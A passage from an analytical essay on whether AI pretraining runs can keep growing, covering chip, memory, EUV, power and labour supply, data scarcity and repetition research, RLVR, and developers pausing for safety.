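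TSMC is also building before all the demand has arrived. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in development and capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026. New 3-nanometre factories should start mass production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and at a second plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. JPMorgan expects TSMC to spend $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028, according to UDN's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. Spending would then grow by about 45% and 21%, far less than doubling each year.

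JPMorgan forecasts that TSMC will add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and another 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual expansion. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 61,000 of TSMC's wafers. If all the new capacity made AI chips, it would raise annual output by about 23 gigawatts in 2027 and another 34 in 2028. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. TSMC's plans therefore look large enough for his figures if AI gets most of the new capacity, but they leave little to spare, and JPMorgan thinks the shortage of advanced wafers will keep widening.

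Musk hopes to add to the supply with Terafab, a Tesla and SpaceX chip factory project. He is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2028 but acknowledges that the date is quite uncertain. Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but would struggle to develop the manufacturing process, which depends on knowledge that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have built up over decades.

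### Memory, packaging and ASML's machines

Memory will probably be the scarcest input until about 2028. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs around 170,000 memory wafers, nearly three times the number it needs from TSMC. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new factories for several years, so Patel expects the shortage to ease little until late 2027 or 2028. Money Morning reports that the memory maker Micron has already sold much of its output for 2027 and that the shortage could get worse in 2028.

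AI companies can get some memory sooner by outbidding phone makers. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone production would fall to about 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, from a peak of 1.4 billion a year, largely because memory had become so expensive. But the stacked, fast memory in AI chips takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as phone memory, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces several gigabytes for phones.

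Packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, has been a bottleneck since 2023. It shouldn't limit chip production in the 2030s, because packaging plants are much simpler than chip factories and companies can expand them faster.

Patel expects the limit to move to ASML by 2028 or 2029. This Dutch company is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. He estimates that making the chips for a gigawatt takes about 2 million passes through an EUV machine. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives roughly 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt's worth of chips each year takes about three and a half machines.

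Chip makers already have 250–300 EUV lithography machines. ASML can make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to around 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700 by then. If all of them made AI chips, the world could add 200 gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year. Chip makers need some of the machines for phone, computer and other chips, so the real limit is lower.

Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt they make possible each year costs $45–50 billion to build. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked why AI companies wouldn't simply pay for more machines. Spending more would raise production only slowly, because each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors and lenses from Carl Zeiss, where perhaps a thousand specialists make them, and thousands of other suppliers would have to expand too. In August, Dylan Patel still expected about 100 machines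 in 2030. He thought the industry might catch up with demand by 2035.

Even so, companies might not have enough money to buy all the machines that could be built. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the roughly 95 gigawatts he expects in 2029 would cost about $4.3 trillion, or 4% of world output. If spending grew 1.7-fold a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2029, enough for about 64 gigawatts.

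### Electricity and builders

Data centres can wait years for permits and a connection to the public grid. Many developers now generate power on site instead, and Patel expects this to supply about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade. The best gas turbines are also scarce, and Musk has said that suppliers had no turbine blades to offer until after 2030. But companies can instead use adapted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered equipment alone, and data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them.

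These alternatives are less efficient, but power is a small part of the total cost. An efficient gas plant costs about $1.5 billion per gigawatt, and a poor substitute might cost $3.5 billion. The extra $2 billion adds only about 4% to the cost of a gigawatt of AI compute.

Patel also thinks that large batteries could free about 200 gigawatts that the American grid keeps in reserve for the hottest days of the year. If the world added 100 gigawatts of chips a year and 70% of them stayed in the United States, as now, those chips would need 84–91 gigawatts of new supply every year, including losses and cooling. At that rate the reserve would last little more than two years, and Patel concedes that the rules for using it would not be easy to arrange.

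The number of workers may be a harder limit. About 5,000 people worked on the Abilene site, which will draw 1.2 gigawatts. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts a year would take over 400,000 workers. That is half the number of electricians in the United States, though many of the workers would do other jobs. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint". He expects builders to ease it by ordering whole rows of servers from factories in Asia, with cooling and wiring already fitted.

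### Political limits

In March, Patel treated permission to build as a nuisance that developers could avoid by going to a remote part of Texas. But in August he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Texas was "holding moratoriums", that New York was banning data centres, and that Ohio was trying to make data centre owners pay the property taxes of everyone living nearby. He made these remarks in passing and didn't say how much construction each measure would stop.

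State limits of this kind would probably delay developers and raise their costs without stopping them, since they can build in other states or in countries such as Malaysia, India and Australia. Even with a year's delay, a data centre takes less time to build than a new chip factory. Delays are expensive when the chips have already arrived, because a chip that lasts five years loses a tenth of its useful life if it sits in a warehouse for six months.

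A national limit would matter far more, because over 70% of new AI data centres are in the United States. Pressure for one could grow as spending rises. The two Patels estimated that 100 gigawatts a year would cost $5 trillion, or $7–10 trillion including the buildings and power plants that developers would have to start in advance for later years. The host reckoned this could take a quarter of the American economy and wondered whether people would refuse to allow it.

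### Training at several sites

Developers could avoid the slowest construction projects by spreading one training run across several sites. Ten 1-gigawatt sites each need a smaller grid connection than one 10-gigawatt site, and builders can work on all ten at once.

The usual way to do this is to keep a copy of the model at every site. Each site trains its copy on a different part of the data, and the sites exchange and average the changes before the next round. Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters, the change to each one takes two bytes, and the sites exchange changes once a minute. Each site would have to send about 20 terabytes a minute, or roughly 330 gigabytes a second. A modern AI chip can send about 100 gigabytes a second to other racks, so the connection between sites would need only about as much capacity as three or four of these chips have.

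So the amount of traffic should not rule out training across sites. Coordination is harder. If every site has to finish before the next round starts, a fault at one site can hold up millions of chips elsewhere. Faults are common in new hardware: about 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips need to go back for repair or at least be taken out and refitted. Patel says training across sites remains difficult. He estimates that Anthropic used under 200 megawatts to pretrain Mythos, although it had gigawatts in total. That could be because linking sites is difficult, or because Anthropic had better uses for the other chips.

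Splitting a training run across several sites can shorten the wait for buildings, power and permits, but the run still needs just as many chips. If a new chip factory takes four to five years to build and a 1-gigawatt site takes two, a developer that splits its run across ten such sites will still be waiting for the factory when the sites are ready.

### Would the next step have to wait until the mid-2030s?

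Nesov thinks chip supply might limit growth, because a single training system needs chips of the same generation, and chip makers would take years to produce enough of them. The table below uses Patel's figures for a rough test of this. It shows what a 14-fold step would need, starting either from the 2-gigawatt systems in Nesov's comment or from the 10 gigawatts he now expects by the end of 2030.

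It assumes that each year's new chips are 1.4 times as fast per gigawatt as the previous year's at the same price, that pretraining gets 25–30% of the developer's compute, and that chips last five years. It also assumes that the world adds chips at the rate Patel forecasts to 2029 and then adds 100 gigawatts a year, half of his EUV ceiling.

| Starting system | New system ready | Its size (gigawatts) | Developer's total (gigawatts) | Share of the world's AI capacity |
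|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gigawatts in 2028 | 2030 | 14 | 48–57 | 14–17% |
| | 2032 | 7 | 24–29 | 5–6% |
| 10 gigawatts at the end of 2030 | 2032 | 71 | 240–290 | 51–62% |
| | 2034 | 36 | 120–145 | 24–29% |
| | 2036 | 19 | 62–74 | 12–15% |

If the developer starts from 2 gigawatts, the step looks possible well before the mid-2030s. OpenAI and Anthropic may each take 20–25% of new compute in 2027, so it is plausible that the developer could get the 14–17% it would need in 2030. The training system itself would use about 7% of the chips made in 2029 and 2030. If factories produced only half as much as Patel expects, the developer would need about 30% of the world's capacity, and the step would more likely be delayed by a year or two.

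Nesov's date makes more sense if chip makers wait for the revenue before they expand. If a developer reached a trillion dollars a year in 2030 and TSMC only then began planning the factories, the chips would arrive in 2034 or 2035. But TSMC has already started building, and a developer that rich could buy chips that would otherwise go to weaker buyers instead of waiting for new ones.

The company would pay a high price for this compute. If it spent 55% of a trillion dollars a year on compute, it could rent 55 gigawatts at $10 billion per gigawatt a year, enough for the first row of the table. At $25 billion, the low end of what Patel thinks the leaders might have to pay, it could rent only 22 gigawatts. The pretraining system would then have about 6 gigawatts, and the 14-fold step would take between four and five years, until 2032 or 2033.

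A developer starting from 10 gigawatts could not complete the step in two years, because it would need more than half of the world's AI compute. A four-year step might be physically possible, but compute alone would cost $1.2–1.45 trillion a year, more than the developer's entire revenue. With $550 billion a year and no rise in prices, the developer could afford 14–17 gigawatts for pretraining and would complete the step in about six and a half years, around 2037. Chip makers could easily supply it by then, so the developer would mainly be waiting for computing to get cheaper.

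## Would the extra compute go into pretraining?

A developer with the money and chips for a much larger pretraining run might still use them for something else. It may not have enough text to train on, other kinds of training may improve its models more, and it also needs chips to run its models for customers.

### How much text a larger run needs

The amount of text a run needs follows from the usual formula for training compute:

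compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

For any amount of compute, some balance between model size and data gives the best model. If that balance is r tokens per active parameter, the model has (tokens ÷ r) active parameters. Compute is then 6 × tokens² ÷ r, which gives:

tokens = √(r × compute ÷ 6)

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov uses 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount he then expected for 2026, needs about 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which his $140 billion system could deliver, needs about 1,400 trillion. Alibaba disclosed a dataset of 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen 3 models, and Meta 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Even Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had only about 240 trillion tokens from before 2023, including junk.

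| Tokens per active parameter | Source of the ratio | Tokens for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (trillion) | Tokens for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 | 115 | 410 |
| 40 | Meta's Llama 3 report of 2024 | 160 | 580 |
| 120 | Nesov, for a model using 1 in 8 of its experts | 280 | 1,000 |
| 240 | Nesov, for a model using 1 in 32 | 400 | 1,400 |

The need for text grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute needs only about 3.2 times the text. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, the need for text grows 1.9-fold a year, and if compute grows 1.4-fold, the need grows by 18%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts growth in the supply of web text at only about 3% a year. A slowdown in spending would therefore slow the growth of the shortage but wouldn't end it.

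The figure of 240 starts from Llama 3, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov multiplied this by six for a mixture-of-experts model that uses one expert in 32. He read the multiplier off a chart in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), by Abnar, Shah and colleagues, who trained models with up to 98% of their experts inactive. For the same compute, models with a larger share of inactive experts did best with more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for more tokens.

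The largest runs in that study used 10²¹ FLOP, so Nesov extrapolates by a factor of 50 million to reach 5 × 10²⁸. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports newer runs in which the optimal number of active parameters also falls as sparsity rises, which supports the direction of his adjustment but not its size. An error in the ratio has a smaller effect on the amount of text needed. If the right ratio were 60 tokens per parameter, a quarter of Nesov's, a run would need half as much text.

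Developers could also make their models less sparse. Nesov estimates that using one expert in about 30 is equivalent to multiplying a dense model's compute by six, and using one in eight is equivalent to multiplying it by three. Moving to the denser design would therefore halve the effective compute, a loss of about two years of progress at 1.4-fold a year, and would reduce the text needed for the larger run from 1,400 trillion tokens to 1,000 trillion. It might also produce a better model for some purposes. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that denser models preserve reasoning ability better when data is limited.

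### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes through a dataset were nearly as good as training on four times as much fresh text. In their formula, each extra pass helps less than the one before but never makes the model worse.

Later experiments found that it can. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They kept the usual benefit of training on more tokens but added a penalty, which in its simplest form is:

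penalty = constant × extra passes × parameters ÷ unique tokens

In one test with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while the paper's formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller. A developer with more compute than text should therefore put much of the extra compute into a larger model.

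Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters and compared them with models that saw only fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after this many passes:

critical number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

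This gives about five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 240.

We can use the formula to roughly test the 14-fold step that Nesov thinks a trillion dollars would buy. His newer estimates make up for a data shortage equally with more passes over the data and a larger model. If a run has only a quarter of the text it needs, the developer makes two passes over it and doubles the number of active parameters. He assumes 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. The table shows results for that amount and for 40 trillion, the size of the larger of the two disclosed datasets, using 240 tokens per parameter throughout.

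| | Passes with 40 trillion unique tokens | Passes with 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 model, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| After a 14-fold step, 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 9.1 | 4.1 |

With 200 trillion tokens, the larger run makes about four passes, and the critical number is about five, so the repeated text keeps more than half its value. With 40 trillion, it makes nine passes, well beyond the critical number, which falls to three or four because the model is larger and has fewer training tokens per parameter. So whether developers can make good use of the extra step depends heavily on how much data they have, which most keep secret. The formula also comes from models more than 100,000 times smaller, so it may not hold at this scale.

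Mixture-of-experts models make the problem harder. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared them with dense models that had the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion. Repetition began to degrade the dense models at about eight passes over the data and the mixture-of-experts models at four. By 32 passes, the dense models performed better. Sensitivity to repetition depended on total parameters, including inactive ones, so the very sparse models that need the most text are also the most degraded by repeating it.

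One commenter on Nesov's post worried that very large datasets already contain repeated information. A model trained on descriptions of 10,000 churches may learn little from another thousand, even if every sentence is new, so a second pass over the data might help much less than it did in small experiments. Nesov replied that ordinary measurements of how models improve with data already include this effect. Chai and Xiong's results also count somewhat against the worry, because the best number of passes barely changed when they increased model size and the amount of unique data together. But nobody has published such a test with tens of trillions of tokens.

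### Getting more from limited text

Researchers have had some success reducing the damage from repetition. Kim and colleagues restricted their models to 200 million tokens and asked how good a model they could train with unlimited compute. With standard settings, more passes over the data or more parameters eventually made the models worse. The best setting for weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation, was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, performance kept improving as models got larger.

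The researchers improved the results further with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match this approach. For an ensemble they actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the figure was 3.75 times. If the larger gain held at the frontier, training on 40 trillion tokens could match the results of the standard method with about 200 trillion. But the researchers tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, so it is far from certain that the gain would hold at that scale.

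An ensemble of eight models would normally cost about eight times as much to serve as a single model. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues trained one small model partly on text the ensemble generated. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for choosing these settings as compute grows. With 100 million training tokens, an earlier method reached its best result at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then got worse. The new method was already better at 10¹⁹ FLOP and was still improving at 10²⁰.

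By their rule of thumb, ensembles become worthwhile when compute exceeds 14,000 × (unique tokens)^1.9. For 40 trillion tokens, that is about 10³⁰ FLOP, several times the compute of the 14-fold step. This is another enormous extrapolation, but it suggests that the data shortage in the experiments is much more severe than the one developers would face in the early 2030s. Developers could probably manage for some years with better settings, a few passes over the data and larger models.

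Some developers already train this way. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, because its researchers had found that repeating good text could work better than a single pass through a larger, lower-quality collection. But Jha and colleagues found that unfiltered web text used once was better than strictly filtered text used 32 times. The best number of repetitions also differs greatly between subjects, according to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), so a developer can repeat some subjects more than others.

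### Synthetic data and video

Developers can also have models write new training text. After its four passes, the Loopie project trained on a mixture of about 1.26 trillion tokens that included synthetic web pages and worked examples of reasoning. Kim and colleagues improved a model with text from another model of the same size. They mixed the generated text with the original data, which avoided the decline that can occur when models train only on model output.

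That technique gets more out of the original text, but it can't supply facts that the text lacks. A commenter on Nesov's post suggested that models might add something new in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. A developer could let a model try each problem many times, keep the correct solutions and pretrain the next model on them. The new model might solve problems on its first attempt that the old one solved only occasionally, and the developer could repeat the process. In biology or engineering, checking an answer often takes a physical experiment, which is much slower.

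Generating synthetic data also uses compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. If a model of the same size generated all the text for a run, that would add at least a third to the run's compute, and more in practice because chips run less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time. Checking the answers and discarding bad ones would add still more.

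Nesov suggested in 2025 that developers might use spare compute to train on video. Video is plentiful but harder to learn from than text, because each frame contains millions of pixels, which can vary in far more ways than the next token of a text, many of them irrelevant. Training on video may help with robots or with understanding images but do little for writing or programming. Half of the 200 trillion tokens in Nesov's newer estimates may not be text, so he already relies on non-text data being useful.

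### Experiments, customers and reinforcement learning

Most of a developer's compute doesn't go into its largest pretraining run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than on the final training runs of models it released. OpenAI spent roughly another $2 billion serving customers.

Giving pretraining only part of a developer's compute doesn't by itself slow its growth. If the largest run always gets a quarter of the compute, it grows as fast as the total. It grows more slowly only while its share is falling. If the share fell from 25% to 10%, the largest run would be 2.5 times smaller than it would otherwise have been. Making up that one-time reduction would take less than nine months at the old growth rate of 3.55-fold a year, but nearly three years if a slowdown in spending cut growth to 1.4-fold.

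The share of compute going into pretraining has already fallen at least once. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could get more improvement for its money at the time by extending post-training, the training that follows pretraining, on a smaller model. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more compute and preparation, and competitors were releasing new models quickly. Epoch AI expected the next major model to use more compute again, because post-training would grow beyond what a small model could benefit from.

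How far developers shift compute towards RLVR depends partly on whether it teaches models new abilities or makes them more reliable at things they can already do. A model that solves a hard problem on 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If RLVR lets the model succeed on the first attempt, customers get a much more useful model, even though it could already solve the problem occasionally.

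In 2025, Nesov leaned towards this second explanation. He cited work by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, who gave models many attempts at each problem before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the kind of problem. More training didn't increase the number of attempts the original models needed to overtake them. Nesov also pointed to the s1 project, in which researchers got a similar improvement from just 1,000 worked examples.

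A commenter objected that some theorem-proving models kept improving as the number of attempts rose to 8,192. Nesov answered that this didn't settle the question without comparing the models to their versions from before RLVR. He also thought RLVR might start to create new abilities with enough compute, as reinforcement learning did for AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

The training runs in that study were short, at most 450 steps, and coding agents have improved enormously since then. Coding agents' success is strong evidence that training after pretraining is worth a lot to customers. It is weaker evidence of where the agents' abilities came from, because the underlying models also improved.

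If RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable, developers will eventually need better pretrained models to keep improving, and some of the extra compute will go back to pretraining. If it creates new abilities and keeps doing so as compute grows, a developer with a trillion dollars of revenue might reasonably spend most of it on RLVR. Pretraining could then grow more slowly even though the company could easily afford a larger run. Its models might still improve faster than before.

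### Has pretraining already stalled?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and compute, argues that pretraining became less important well before any shortage of money. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he separated three things that people often confuse. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as compute, data and parameters increase. Growth in training compute is how much more compute developers use each year. The value of scaling is how much practical improvement each tenfold increase in compute brings.

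Ord thinks the scaling laws may well still hold. But he believes that annual growth in training compute for leading models fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase now brings less improvement. He suggests that developers may have already used all the books and have only things like Reddit comments left to add. Epoch AI estimates that almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had only about twice GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much as GPT-4, but OpenAI soon withdrew it. Ord roughly estimates that larger pretraining runs now contribute half as much to AI progress as they did before GPT-4.

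Another forum member replied with Nesov's argument that GPT-4.5's modest improvement was to be expected, because it used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, while GPT-4 used about 100 times as much as GPT-3. The next full 100-fold increase would not arrive until sometime between 2028 and 2030.

Nesov also has a hardware explanation for the pause, which doesn't depend on pretraining having lost its value. To generate text, chips must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and a model spread across many servers responds slowly. He estimates that a pair of Nvidia H100 servers could run a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters at a reasonable speed. The best model for the compute available in 2024 would have had about 4.2 trillion, so a developer could have trained it but would have struggled to sell it. Two racks of the later Blackwell chips can hold about 27 trillion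 parameters, enough for the largest models he expected in 2026.

Ord thinks pretraining stalled partly because large models are hard to serve, so he and Nesov disagree mainly about whether the pause was temporary. Nesov now estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2026. No developer has confirmed his figure for 2026, but if it is right, growth has recovered from the slump Ord described.

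The value of each step is harder to measure. Nesov tries to estimate it by adjusting compute for sparsity and scarce data. His 2028 model has about 15 times the pretraining compute of his 2026 model. Greater sparsity doubles the benefit to 30-fold, and the shortage of text reduces it to about 20-fold. Between 2028 and 2031, compute grows 11-fold, but sparsity adds nothing further and text becomes scarcer. He estimates that this step is about two thirds as large as the first on a logarithmic scale, or roughly sevenfold. Effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year until 2028 and only twofold a year after that. On these estimates, the slowdown begins before budgets stop growing, and the extra compute funded by a trillion dollars of revenue would improve models less than the same multiple of compute did in the 2020s.

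### Would slower pretraining mean slower progress?

Developers also learn to train equally good models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but it lets us roughly compare the two sources of progress:

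| | Growth in training compute | Gain from better methods | Combined growth per year | Speed compared with the 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets still rising | 3.55-fold | 2.8-fold | 10-fold | 100% |
| Budgets flat, methods improving as before | 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 60% |
| Budgets flat, methods improving half as fast | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 37% |

The last column compares how long effective compute takes to grow by the same multiple. Training compute alone would grow at only about 27% of its former speed, so better methods make the slowdown much milder, at least at first.

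The scenario in the middle row probably can't last. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. If a developer's total compute grows more slowly, the number and size of its experiments will too. The commenter who expected visible effects only around 2031 or 2032 guessed that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of improvement in methods would take two or three years to halve. He had low confidence in this, but such a delay seems likely, since researchers would still have plenty of ideas to try on existing chips.

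Capable AI systems might also do more of the research. This would help most if developers are short of people to design and program experiments. If they are short of chips to run the experiments on, automated researchers would mostly have to wait for chips too. They could still make better use of each experiment, which might offset some of the slowdown.

The delay also affects revenue. A developer whose training budget levelled off in 2029 could probably keep releasing noticeably better models, and attracting customers with them, for two or three years. If sales reached a trillion dollars a year in that time, it could resume the growth in pretraining before most people noticed a slowdown. But investors who judged progress by the latest models might keep funding larger systems for a while after the returns began to shrink.

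### Choosing to hold back

Developers can also hold back a training run even when they have the money, chips and data for it. Some slowed their work for safety reasons in 2026, while revenue and investment were still rising.

A short pause has little lasting effect on the size of training runs. With training compute growing 3.55-fold a year, a developer that stops for three months has a model trained on about 27% less compute than it would otherwise have had by that date. But the chips it ordered earlier keep arriving, so its next run can use the larger system and catch up. A pause changes the long-run trend only if it lasts long enough for the developer to order fewer chips, or if the developer pauses again before each increase in compute.

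Long pauses in training are expensive for a company with fixed payments, such as Anthropic. It could use the idle chips to serve customers, which would reduce the loss and might raise revenue for a time. A developer worried about what its agents might do during training could also pause reinforcement learning and continue pretraining. Reinforcement learning often lets a model run programs and use other tools, while a model in pretraining only predicts text.

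If the leading developer paused out of caution but its rivals carried on, growth in the largest models would slow only until a rival caught up, perhaps within months. Slowing it for years would take an agreement among the main developers or government regulation.

More revenue doesn't make a pause less likely. It would help a developer afford one, but it would also give the company more to lose. An AI system that earned a trillion dollars a year would probably do a large share of the work people do now, often with little supervision, so its mistakes could do much more damage than those of today's models. A company that met Nesov's condition might therefore have its strongest reasons yet to delay the next step, even though it could pay for it.
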